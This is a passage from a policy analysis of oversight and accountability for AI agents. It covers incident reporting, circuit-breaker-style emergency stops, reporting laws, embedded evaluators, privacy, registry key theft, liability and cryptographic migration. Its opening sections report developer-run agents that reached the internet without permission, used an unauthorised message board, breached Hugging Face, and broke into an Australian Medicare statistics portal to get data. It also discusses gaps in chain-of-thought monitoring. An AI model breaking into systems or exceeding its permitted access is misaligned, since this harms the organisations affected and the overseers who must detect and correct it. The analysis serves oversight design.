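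OpenAI had earlier warnings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using an unauthorised message board. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board and let the tests resume after repairs. A security alert on 19 July prompted the investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

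OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' chains of thought, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Still, OpenAI could have used the monitor it had, so the failure was partly due to gaps in coverage and communication between teams.

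OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default might have helped in early July, but an agent can do a lot in half an hour. If the 17,000 events at Hugging Face had been spread evenly over three days, about 120 would have occurred in each half-hour.

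### The breach of the Medicare portal

In Australia, the developer, OpenAI, eventually found a breach that the platform had missed. It had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. When the agent could not get some of the data it was looking for, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public information. The portal held aggregate data on health spending, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

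Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.

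Nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours. Its security team confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he called both the delay and the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable.

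OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so reading the agency's inbox sooner would have saved little time. However, the agency also failed to detect the break-in itself during those 83 days.

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, which work well for deliberate cyberattacks, were not designed to recognise an incident in which nobody had ordered the attack. The review recommended that the government consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents, with deadlines.

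Both breaches came from agents that a developer was running internally. A customer may complain when its agent misbehaves, but nobody outside the company is watching an internal test. Because both incidents involved the same developer, they are weak evidence of how well others monitor their agents, although PM&C notes that Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents.

### Why companies would pool their records

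Some failures are invisible to every company that experiences them. Suppose 500 hotels each receive an average of two cancelled agent bookings a day, and an attacker's prompt injection then causes one extra cancellation at each hotel. If cancellations are independent, each hotel's daily number normally varies by about 1.4 (the square root of 2), so one more gives it no reason to worry. The total across all 500 hotels normally varies by only about 32, so an observer with the combined figures would notice the rise from 1,000 to 1,500 on the first day.

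Chan proposes monitoring of this kind, with anonymised records from many companies, and compares it to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). Before the 2008 crisis, the insurer AIG had sold banks around the world protection on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. Regulators supervised individual firms, but none was responsible for the danger to the whole system. Congress created FSOC in 2010 to fill this gap. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its other voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and the main financial regulators. A research office supports it and can subpoena data from financial companies.

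FSOC can also place a nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure could threaten the financial system. It did this to four companies in 2013 and 2014. One of them, MetLife, persuaded a court to overturn the decision in 2016, and FSOC had released the other three by the end of 2018. It is therefore easier for a regulator to see a risk across many companies than to keep the power to act on it.

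A similar council for agents could bring together cybersecurity, consumer protection and financial regulators. It would need to measure how many businesses depend on the same model, because one fault could affect them all. It could also count unauthorised access attempts, disputed purchases and similar errors at unrelated companies. Banks already report standard figures to regulators, but agent developers have no common definition of an error, so somebody would have to write one before the totals were useful.

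The Frontier Model Forum is the closest private equivalent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These companies can share technical details they would not want to publish, without waiting for a law.

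The agreement covers model developers but not the organizations whose systems their agents access. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia signed it, so a warning shared only among the six companies would not have reached either victim. Members may also withhold embarrassing incidents, and they cannot report incidents they have not noticed. Chan adds that even where such monitoring exists, academics and other independent researchers may not have access to the data.

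### How stock markets stop trading

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 per cent in a day. US regulators responded by approving circuit breakers, rules that halt trading across the market when prices fall too far. The current rules measure the fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3.25 p.m. | From 3.25 p.m. until the 4 p.m. close |
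|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

If the index had closed at 7,000, the first halt would come at 6,510, the next at 6,090 and the last at 5,600. The 7 and 13 per cent halts can each happen only once a day. Trading stopped four times under these rules in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Because the rules are set in advance, the exchanges do not have to decide in the middle of a panic whether to stop trading.

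A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. Regulators introduced it after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when many prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The rule can halt one share without stopping the whole market, but many such halts can cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

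A badly chosen threshold can also cause the panic it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour, and regulators then suspended the rule.

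### An emergency stop for agents

No single public number tracks agents' activity second by second, as a share index tracks share prices, so an emergency stop would have to rely on several measures. These could include the number of platforms reporting break-ins by the same model, the share of agents' payments that customers dispute, or a sudden rise in rejected credentials. Each measure would need a normal range, because a tenfold rise in agents' purchases could be an attack or the start of the Christmas sales.

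Responses could escalate in stages, as they do in stock markets. If 20 unrelated shops reported the same false orders within an hour, payment companies might hold large purchases by the affected agents for 15 minutes. If the problem spread, platforms might stop those agents from opening accounts. The developer would shut the model down only if narrower measures failed. These figures are illustrative. China's experience suggests testing any thresholds before making them automatic.

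Several organisations could trigger a stop, but each controls something different.

| Who acts | What it can stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every agent on its own servers | Downloaded copies of the model |
| Platform or web traffic company | Agents' access to the sites it controls | Activity on other sites |
| Payment company | Purchases through its network | Free services and other ways to pay |
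| Credential issuer | Dealings with anyone who checks the credential | Break-ins, which need no credential |
| Government | Companies within its jurisdiction, by legal order | Foreign companies and people who ignore the order |

The developer can usually stop an agent fastest and most completely, but loses money by doing so. A government does not have that conflict, but may learn of the problem too late. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 to let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) mentions it among several bills on AI agents and notes that other AI bills had made little progress in Congress.

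Under a shared procedure, a developer or platform could impose a short pause on its own but would need a regulator's approval to extend it. The company could respond without waiting for an official, and the time limit would restrict its ability to use an alleged emergency to exclude a competitor. The regulator would need staff available outside office hours, since the attackers who breached Hugging Face spread through its systems over a weekend.

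Stopping an agent can also do harm. Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but an agent stopped halfway through a task may have paid for a flight but not the hotel, or cancelled a hospital's old order for medicine without placing the new one. Agents would need a safe way to finish or undo what they had started. An attacker who knew the thresholds might also fake enough reports to shut down every agent a rival company used. Platforms could reduce this risk by accepting reports only from verified businesses and checking a sample before acting.

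### What outsiders can learn

The arrangements that existed or were on the table in late 2026 differ mainly in who receives information and how soon.

| Arrangement | Compulsory? | Who receives the information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Other members | No published deadline |
| Model deployment cards | No | The public, with some details reserved for auditors or regulators | Every three months |
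| California's SB 53 | Yes | A state emergency agency | Within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The state | Within 72 hours |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | Mostly not | The organisation running the agents | Continuously |
| Embedded evaluators | No | The evaluators, then the public | When they publish |

#### Deployment cards

AI companies already publish reports on how their models performed in tests before release. Hadfield and colleagues propose adding a regular "model deployment card" on what models do after release. It would cover customers' use, including misuse, successful attempts to get round safeguards, and reports to law enforcement. It would also cover use inside the company, including cheating by agents, their attempts to escape, and signs that they are colluding. Most of this information already exists, so the cost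 should be low, and if one company published a card, others could come under pressure to do the same.

The cards would be more useful for spotting trends than for raising alarms. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach after the second quarter had ended, so it would first have appeared in the third-quarter card, published after 30 September, by which time Australia already knew about it. The cards could also make companies that check more thoroughly look worse. If one company checks all of its agents' work and finds 40 escape attempts, while another checks a tenth and finds 4, the first would report ten times as many even though both may have the same problem. A card would have to state how much work the company had checked and how.

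#### Reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports, so a victim does not have to rely on the developer. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

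The definition of an incident is narrow. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophe, which the law associates with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring or controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the Hugging Face breach met all of those conditions. The Medicare breach, which exposed aggregate statistics, would be even harder to classify as an incident.

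New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows California's law, shortens the deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If these laws had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 27 August in California and 15 August in New York, both well before 10 September. However, neither deadline would have made OpenAI find the breach sooner, and a report to a state agency would not by itself have informed the victim.

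Australia plans a broader duty to report incidents. On 10 November 2026, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that would enforce standards for advanced AI companies operating in the country. The standards would require companies to quickly report incidents such as "misaligned behavior" (conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions), according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government had not yet set the penalties.

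That wording would cover both 2026 breaches but could also cover much trivial misconduct. If one run in a million violated a developer's intentions, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. The regulator could require immediate notice only when an agent enters someone else's system or evades its developer's controls, and accept totals for the rest. It could also require the developer to notify the victim through a staffed emergency contact, which would have prevented the wait in Services Australia's inbox.

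#### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would give NIST a year to write standards for how organisations verify agents, test their security and keep tamper-proof logs of what they do. Organisations would also maintain a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal civilian agencies would apply them, and the bill would push companies seeking new federal contracts to meet them.

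In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer compares the bill to requiring a licence plate on every car. The comparison overstates the bill's effect, because it would create no public register like the one for licence plates, and most organisations could ignore its standards. An inventory would still help a hospital that does not know which agents its suppliers have installed. It would not list an intruder, but it would make an unfamiliar agent easier to notice. The bill would strengthen monitoring by the organisations where agents operate, but do less about what developers know and do not share.

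#### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can look for problems that a developer has overlooked or would rather not report. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

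OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements covering the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The scope of an investigation can matter as much as the right to publish its findings. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July. They produced a 91-page analysis of how the agents carried out the attack. The warnings in May and OpenAI's slow detection afterwards fell outside those dates, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for an account of both.

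Bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, depend on an agreement with the company they examine and can only publish or complain. But examiners usually keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so an evaluator's report may tell the public more. A law could combine these advantages by guaranteeing evaluators' access and letting them alert a regulator immediately, even while the company is still reviewing their public report for secrets.

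### When monitoring becomes surveillance

An agent's logs can reveal its principal's illnesses, debts, travel plans and political donations. A government with access to everyone's logs could learn more about people than it could from telephone bills. Chan warns that monitoring systems could also leak this information to attackers. Designers have suggested several protections, but each has gaps.

**Aggregation** means sharing totals instead of individual records. In the hotel example, the observer needs to know that cancellations rose by 500, not who cancelled. But totals can still expose people. If a clinic reports 412 appointments booked by agents, and 411 when it excludes one patient's agent, anyone with both figures knows that patient's agent booked one.

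Differential privacy adds random noise to each published total so that one person's presence barely changes the result. If a central body collected the hotels' figures and added noise of about 10 to the total, the jump from 1,000 to 1,500 would remain obvious, but the central body would see each hotel's true figures. If the 500 hotels did not trust it and each added the same amount of noise before reporting, the combined error would typically be around 220 (10 times the square root of 500), and a jump of 500 would be much harder to tell from chance. Cryptography can let a group compute a total without revealing the individual figures to anyone, which reduces this problem but makes the system more complicated. Aggregated data also cannot identify the agent responsible, so investigators need another source to find it.

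**Escrow** with a neutral third party, which Hadfield and colleagues propose for agents' registration records, could also protect agents' activity logs. It would keep officials from browsing the logs, but it would put valuable information in one place. In 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. Dividing the decryption key among several organisations would make such a theft harder. It would also slow urgent investigations, and nobody could use the logs to detect an attack in progress while they remained encrypted.

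**Warrants** require officials to convince a judge before they search, but how much this protects people depends on what the judge may approve. From 2006, a secret US court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which the public learned about in 2013. Congress ended that programme in 2015 and left the records with the telephone companies, from which the government could request those connected to specific targets. In 2018 the National Security Agency still collected more than 434 million call records, including duplicates, under orders for 11 targets, because each order also covered the people whom a target's contacts had called. An order for everyone who had dealt with a suspicious agent could also cover many people beyond its target if the agent had thousands of customers. Lawmakers could limit such orders to direct dealings with the agent and require officials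 to delete unrelated records.

Private monitoring raises some of the same dangers. A developer that reads its agents' reasoning to catch misbehaviour also reads what customers have told the agents, and authorities can demand whatever it keeps. Short retention periods would limit the damage from thefts and official requests, but they can also prevent a developer from discovering misbehaviour late. OpenAI found the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened, and could not have done so if it had already deleted the logs.

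Governments could improve their monitoring considerably without using customers' data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were not working for customers, so a government could require developers to monitor their internal tests, keep the logs and report break-ins without learning what anyone had bought or read. Finding faults in agents that people use every day is harder, because the evidence is in those people's purchases and messages. For these agents, regulators could start with totals from platforms and ask a court for individual records only after the totals had shown a problem.

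## Oversight, security and accountability under each model

Accountability is about who must explain and pay when, for example, an agent breaks into a portal. Monitoring can reveal the break-in, but it doesn't settle that question. Accountability applies to the people who deploy agents and to whoever runs the registries, payment systems and logs that others rely on.

People use "accountability" so loosely that Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as fines, a veto or a ruined career. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only supplying information. The forum need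 not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman who exposes waste usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism, which requires having someone to answer to. A registry can be careful and honest and still have nobody to answer to. Publishing an annual security report does not change that, because no particular body has to read the report or can demand a better one.

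Oversight is the ability of outsiders to see what happens and intervene. Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. An inspector who stops a registry from using an outdated key exercises oversight, even if nobody later has to justify the delay in replacing it. A court that fines the registry a year later holds it accountable, though the judges did not observe the problem when it happened.

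Traceability only links an act to a person. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose would give a victim the name needed to start a claim. Chan and colleagues add that several people may share responsibility for one agent, including the employee who used it, the manager who reviewed its work and their employer. An act may also be traced to a company with no human managers. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to create companies that people own but only agents run, and Delaware has a similar proposal. Hadfield and colleagues warn that giving agents legal personhood could let people shift liability onto the agents.

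Infrastructure operators also answer to different groups under each model. A state registry may face parliament, courts, auditors and the press, each with its own standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A company answers mainly to its customers, its shareholders, the courts and any regulator with power over it. A consortium answers mainly to its members, who may be the companies it is supposed to discipline, as with American telephone carriers.

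### A stolen signing key

Suppose a registry has issued credentials to 10 million agents. A thief copies its signing key and uses it elsewhere to sign 10,000 false credentials. For each one, a seller accepts the credential and ships $400 of goods on credit, for a total loss of $4 million. Anyone who traces the agents finds only invented names or people who know nothing about the orders, so the registry itself has to answer for the loss.

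The false credentials pass every cryptographic check because their signatures are genuine. The registry has no list of them, so it cannot cancel them individually. It can cancel the signing key, but that also disables all 10 million honest agents, or 1,000 for every false one. If it had divided its customers among 100 keys, cancelling one would disable only 100,000 honest agents. Software issuing 1,000 replacements a second could restore all 10 million in under three hours, as long as the registry could still identify its real customers.

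Who notices the theft depends more on the system's design than on its owner. The registry never sees the false credentials if sellers check signatures themselves. If sellers instead ask the registry about every agent, it can spot the false credentials at once, but it also learns which sellers each agent uses. As a compromise, sellers could send the registry one credential in every hundred, chosen at random. By the time the thief had used 300 false credentials, the registry would have a 95 per cent chance of having received at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

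In 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China obtained a Microsoft key and used it to forge login tokens and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the US State Department noticed first, on 15 June, at least a month after the attack began. Its staff had written their own alert, using logs that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. The department told Microsoft the next day. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims and cancel the key, which it did on 24 June.

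The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced the keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and stopped in 2021 after the procedure led to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw it also worked for business and government accounts. A registry could make the same mistake if its key for approving agents that order coffee could also approve agents that open bank accounts.

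Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. It had published a probable cause in September 2023 and realised soon afterwards that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the US Cyber Safety Review Board. Microsoft might not have corrected the post without an outside body that could keep questioning it.

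The three kinds of operator would handle the theft of a registry's key differently.

| | State | Company | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would notice? | Sellers, or the national cybersecurity agency | Sellers, or the company's own staff | Members, if they pool their reports |
| Who can revoke the key? | The agency, if the law gives it emergency powers | The company, without asking anyone | The staff, if members have delegated the decision |
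| Who compensates? | Taxpayers, where the law allows a claim | The company, often up to a cap | The consortium, from its reserves or insurance |
| Who can be sued? | The state, where it has given up its immunity | The company, most easily by its customers | The consortium, but rarely its members |
| Who can be replaced? | Ministers, officials and contractors | The company, if sellers accept another registry | The operator and staff, by the members |

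### What victims could recover

#### From a state

Traditionally, nobody could sue a government without its consent. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows many claims for negligence but excludes decisions that involve policy judgement. If officials postponed replacing a cryptographic key to spend the money elsewhere, the government could argue that this exclusion protected it. Claimants would have a better case if a regulation had set a date for replacing the key, because the officials would have had no choice to make.

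Most European states also exempted all public bodies from criminal liability when Bovens wrote in 2007, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted it for both central and local government. Civil claims are easier. For example, a 2014 EU regulation makes a member state liable if it intentionally or negligently fails in certain duties towards people who use its electronic identity scheme across borders.

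Constitutions also give people rights against a public registry. A public registry that suspends an honest trader's agent normally has to give reasons and a chance to object, although it can act first in an emergency. The US Constitution rarely puts such duties on private companies, even when they do public work. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind a private nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run public access television channels. A trader who is wrongly excluded may therefore have a stronger case if a state runs the registry than if a company does, although a seller who loses money to a forged credential may have a weaker one.

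#### From a company

A company has no immunity, but its contracts can provide some of the same protection. Many technology contracts cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a seller that paid a registry $500 a year and lost $20,000 to 50 false orders could recover at most $500. A seller that only checked signatures might have no contract with the registry, and American courts often reject negligence claims from strangers whose losses are purely financial.

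The dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike shows how large the gap between a customer's losses and a provider's liability can be. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta estimated its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Such caps often do not apply to gross negligence, and in 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue that claim.

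Lawmakers can improve victims' chances of compensation without taking over the company. Victims normally have to prove that a company was negligent, but the 2014 EU regulation requires issuers of the most closely supervised kind of electronic certificate to prove that they were not. Issuers can still limit their liability by telling customers about the limits in advance. A similar rule for agent registries would help sellers who cannot find out how a registry stored its key.

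#### From a consortium

A consortium that runs a registry can be sued for running it carelessly, but it may not have enough money to pay damages. Let's Encrypt's entire budget for 2020 would not have covered the $4 million loss in the stolen-key example, and its sponsors would not normally have to make up the difference. Members of an agent registry could agree in advance to cover its losses, or buy insurance, but either would raise the cost of joining.

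Consortia that only write standards have even less legal responsibility. They usually publish their standards without any guarantee, and the companies that use them make their own decisions. Courts have still occasionally held standards bodies liable. In 1996, New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks in the case of a patient who caught HIV from a 1984 transfusion. The association had resisted a screening test, and blood banks relied heavily on its advice. Other courts have rejected such claims when the standards body could not make anyone follow its rules. That defence would be harder to make for a body whose protocol every large AI assistant has adopted.

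### Breaches of state and private identity systems

Breaches have affected identity records held by both public and private organisations. *Latvian officials resign after cyberattack exposes data on 1.2 million people* (Antoniuk, August 2026) reported that hackers had taken payment records from Latvia's vehicle registration agency. The records covered two-thirds of the population and went back to 2008. They included personal identification numbers, number plates and some addresses, but no passwords.

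A few weeks later, a criminal marketplace offered access to scans of 153 million North American driving licences. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, links the scans to IDScan, a private company that verifies identities. IDScan said it learned of the breach on about 1 September, the day a journalist revealed it. Three days later it posted a notice on its website and instructed search engines not to list the page. It did not say how many people the breach affected.

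In two older data breaches, one at a government agency and one at a private company, settlements came to about $3 for each person affected. In 2015, the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 22 million people, including millions of fingerprints. The office and its contractor settled for $63 million. A 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed about 147 million people, and the company agreed to pay consumers up to $425 million. Victims could sue the personnel office only because a 1974 privacy law waives federal agencies' immunity for intentional or wilful violations.

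These cases help separate three influences on security, but they are too few and too different to show whether states or companies protect records better.

**Concentration** exposes more records in a single breach, but splitting a registry can make a damaging key theft more likely. Suppose each registry has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of a serious breach in which both its records and its key are stolen. If one registry of 10 million agents is split into ten equal registries, each breach exposes only a tenth of the records. But if every seller accepts credentials from all ten, as browsers accept certificates from every trusted authority, a thief with any one key can deceive every seller, and the chance of at least one theft in a year rises to 9.6 per cent. Restricting each registry's key to its own customers would reduce this danger. State provision tends to be concentrated because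 a country usually has only one registry, but private provision can be concentrated too. The key stolen from Microsoft could open almost any account on its email service worldwide.

**Incentives** depend on who suffers from bad publicity. Latvian officials resigned, but the agency kept its customers because drivers had nowhere else to register. A company can lose customers, as DigiNotar did when browsers rejected its certificates, but large companies are harder to leave. Microsoft also earned money from premium licences that included the logs customers needed to detect the attack, though after criticism it agreed to provide more logs at no extra charge. A consortium's members share the embarrassment of a breach, so each has less reason to pay to prevent one.

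**Speed of repair** depends on who has the authority to act and how many people must take part. Microsoft cancelled its stolen key eight days after the State Department's warning, and customers did not have to replace anything. Outside researchers told Estonia on 30 August 2017 about a weakness in the chips of its ID cards, and the police board suspended the certificates on 760,000 cards 65 days later, on 3 November. The Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that by the end of March, Estonians had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95 per cent of the cards in electronic use.

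The two cases are not fully comparable, because hackers were already using Microsoft's key, whereas Estonia knew of no attack on its cards and had time to prepare replacements. Few private companies could have persuaded half a million people to update their cards in a few months.

### Who can change everyone's algorithms

If someone found a way to forge an algorithm's signatures, every registry using that algorithm would be as exposed as if its key had been stolen. New keys would not help, because their signatures could be forged too. Registries, agents and sellers would all have to switch to a different algorithm.

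This danger became less remote on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first and were withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

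CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) separates these secret findings from results Anthropic had already published on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM helps two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Anthropic had not broken either, but was less confident in them over the long run. A registry that switches to ML-DSA now might therefore have to switch again later, so it needs to be able to replace any algorithm without rebuilding its system.

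For agents' credentials, a change would take three steps:

1. Sellers update their software to accept both the old and the new signatures.
2. Registries and principals start signing with the new algorithm.
3. Sellers reject the old signatures.

A forger can keep using the old algorithm until sellers stop accepting it. But a seller that stops early loses orders from honest agents that have not switched, so each seller has a reason to wait for the others. The new signatures are also larger. One common current type needs 96 bytes for a signature and public key, while the smallest version of ML-DSA needs 3,732. A delegation that passes through three agents would grow from 288 bytes to about 11 kilobytes, which an airline's server could handle but a cheap payment device might not.

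Several organisations set dates for changing, but each date covers only part of the internet.

| Who decides | What must change | When |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | New purchases for national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| US President, by executive order | Federal government systems | By 2030, instead of 2035 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |

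*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the first three dates. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Governments have the most direct power over what they buy, but a hotel in Lisbon can ignore an American purchasing rule.

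Large technology companies can force security changes on systems they do not run. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) records that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle support the US government's call to change quickly. The group includes the makers of the main browsers and of some leading AI assistants, as well as the largest cloud companies. If they all stopped accepting old signatures on the same day, most of the internet would have to follow, but the statement does not set a date for this.

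Browser makers have forced such a change before. Certificate authorities used to rely on SHA-1, a hash function. Researchers published a theoretical attack on it in 2005, and NIST told federal agencies to stop using it for new signatures after 2013. Many websites kept their old certificates until the main browsers began rejecting them in early 2017. That February, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, which showed that the attack worked in practice.

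A state registry could order its customers to change but would depend on foreign sellers to accept the new signatures. A consortium could agree on the new algorithm and a timetable, but its largest members would have to enforce them. The most promising arrangement is for public agencies to test algorithms and set a deadline, and for the companies that run the main assistants and payment networks to refuse old signatures once it passes. Small sellers would need help meeting the deadline to avoid being cut off.

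The December findings also show how much everyone else depends on a few organisations. The two AI companies and the US government did not say which algorithms were weak. Secrecy reduces the risk that criminals will exploit the weaknesses, but it also means that a registry in another country cannot judge how quickly it needs to act unless its government has been told.

### Do mixed models combine strengths or blur responsibility?

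A government can set the rules and leave a company to run the system, hoping to combine public authority with private expertise. Critics usually object that each can blame the other when something fails. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible.

Estonia's ID card supports both views. The police issued the cards and a state agency looked after the wider system, while private companies made the cards (Gemalto) and their chips (Infineon). Public officials and private engineers together fixed the 2017 security weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it, but deciding who was at fault went much worse.

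The police accused Gemalto of failing to pass on what it knew about a weakness in the cards. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* reports that the state first learned of the weakness on 30 August, when the researchers contacted it, but Postimees' *Police to take Gemalto to court* describes a report that the police had heard of it in June. Postimees' *Cyber-lollygagging cost the state millions* cites a friendly letter from a senior official to a businessman who had made the cards for years. It also predicted that the police would abandon much of a €20 million claim.

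The police made a larger claim over a separate fault. The contract required each card's private key to be generated on the card, so that no other copy could exist. ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* reports the accusation that Gemalto had generated keys elsewhere for years. The two sides eventually settled all their disputes for €2.2 million.

Replacing the supplier did not settle responsibility either. ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects appeal of ID-card producer regarding public tender* reports that Estonia chose another company, now called Idemia, in April 2017, before the researchers raised the alarm. Gemalto, which had made the cards since 2001, therefore lost the work for reasons unrelated to their warning. The French company Thales then bought Gemalto, under an agreement described in The Express Tribune's *Thales agrees 4.8 billion euro Gemalto takeover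 to trump rival French bid*. Thales now supplies Estonia's new cards under an eight-year agreement. Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia* says their security can be upgraded without replacing the cards, so Estonia at least bought protection against a repeat of 2017.

Having a single operator makes it easier to identify who was responsible, but it does not guarantee consequences. The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed Microsoft for a series of avoidable errors and called its security culture inadequate, but the board could only make recommendations. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that the administration removed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese-linked attacks on telephone companies. Like the FTC's commissioners, they could not prevent the President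 from removing them. Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* describes an attempt by Senator Warner and others to bring the board back.

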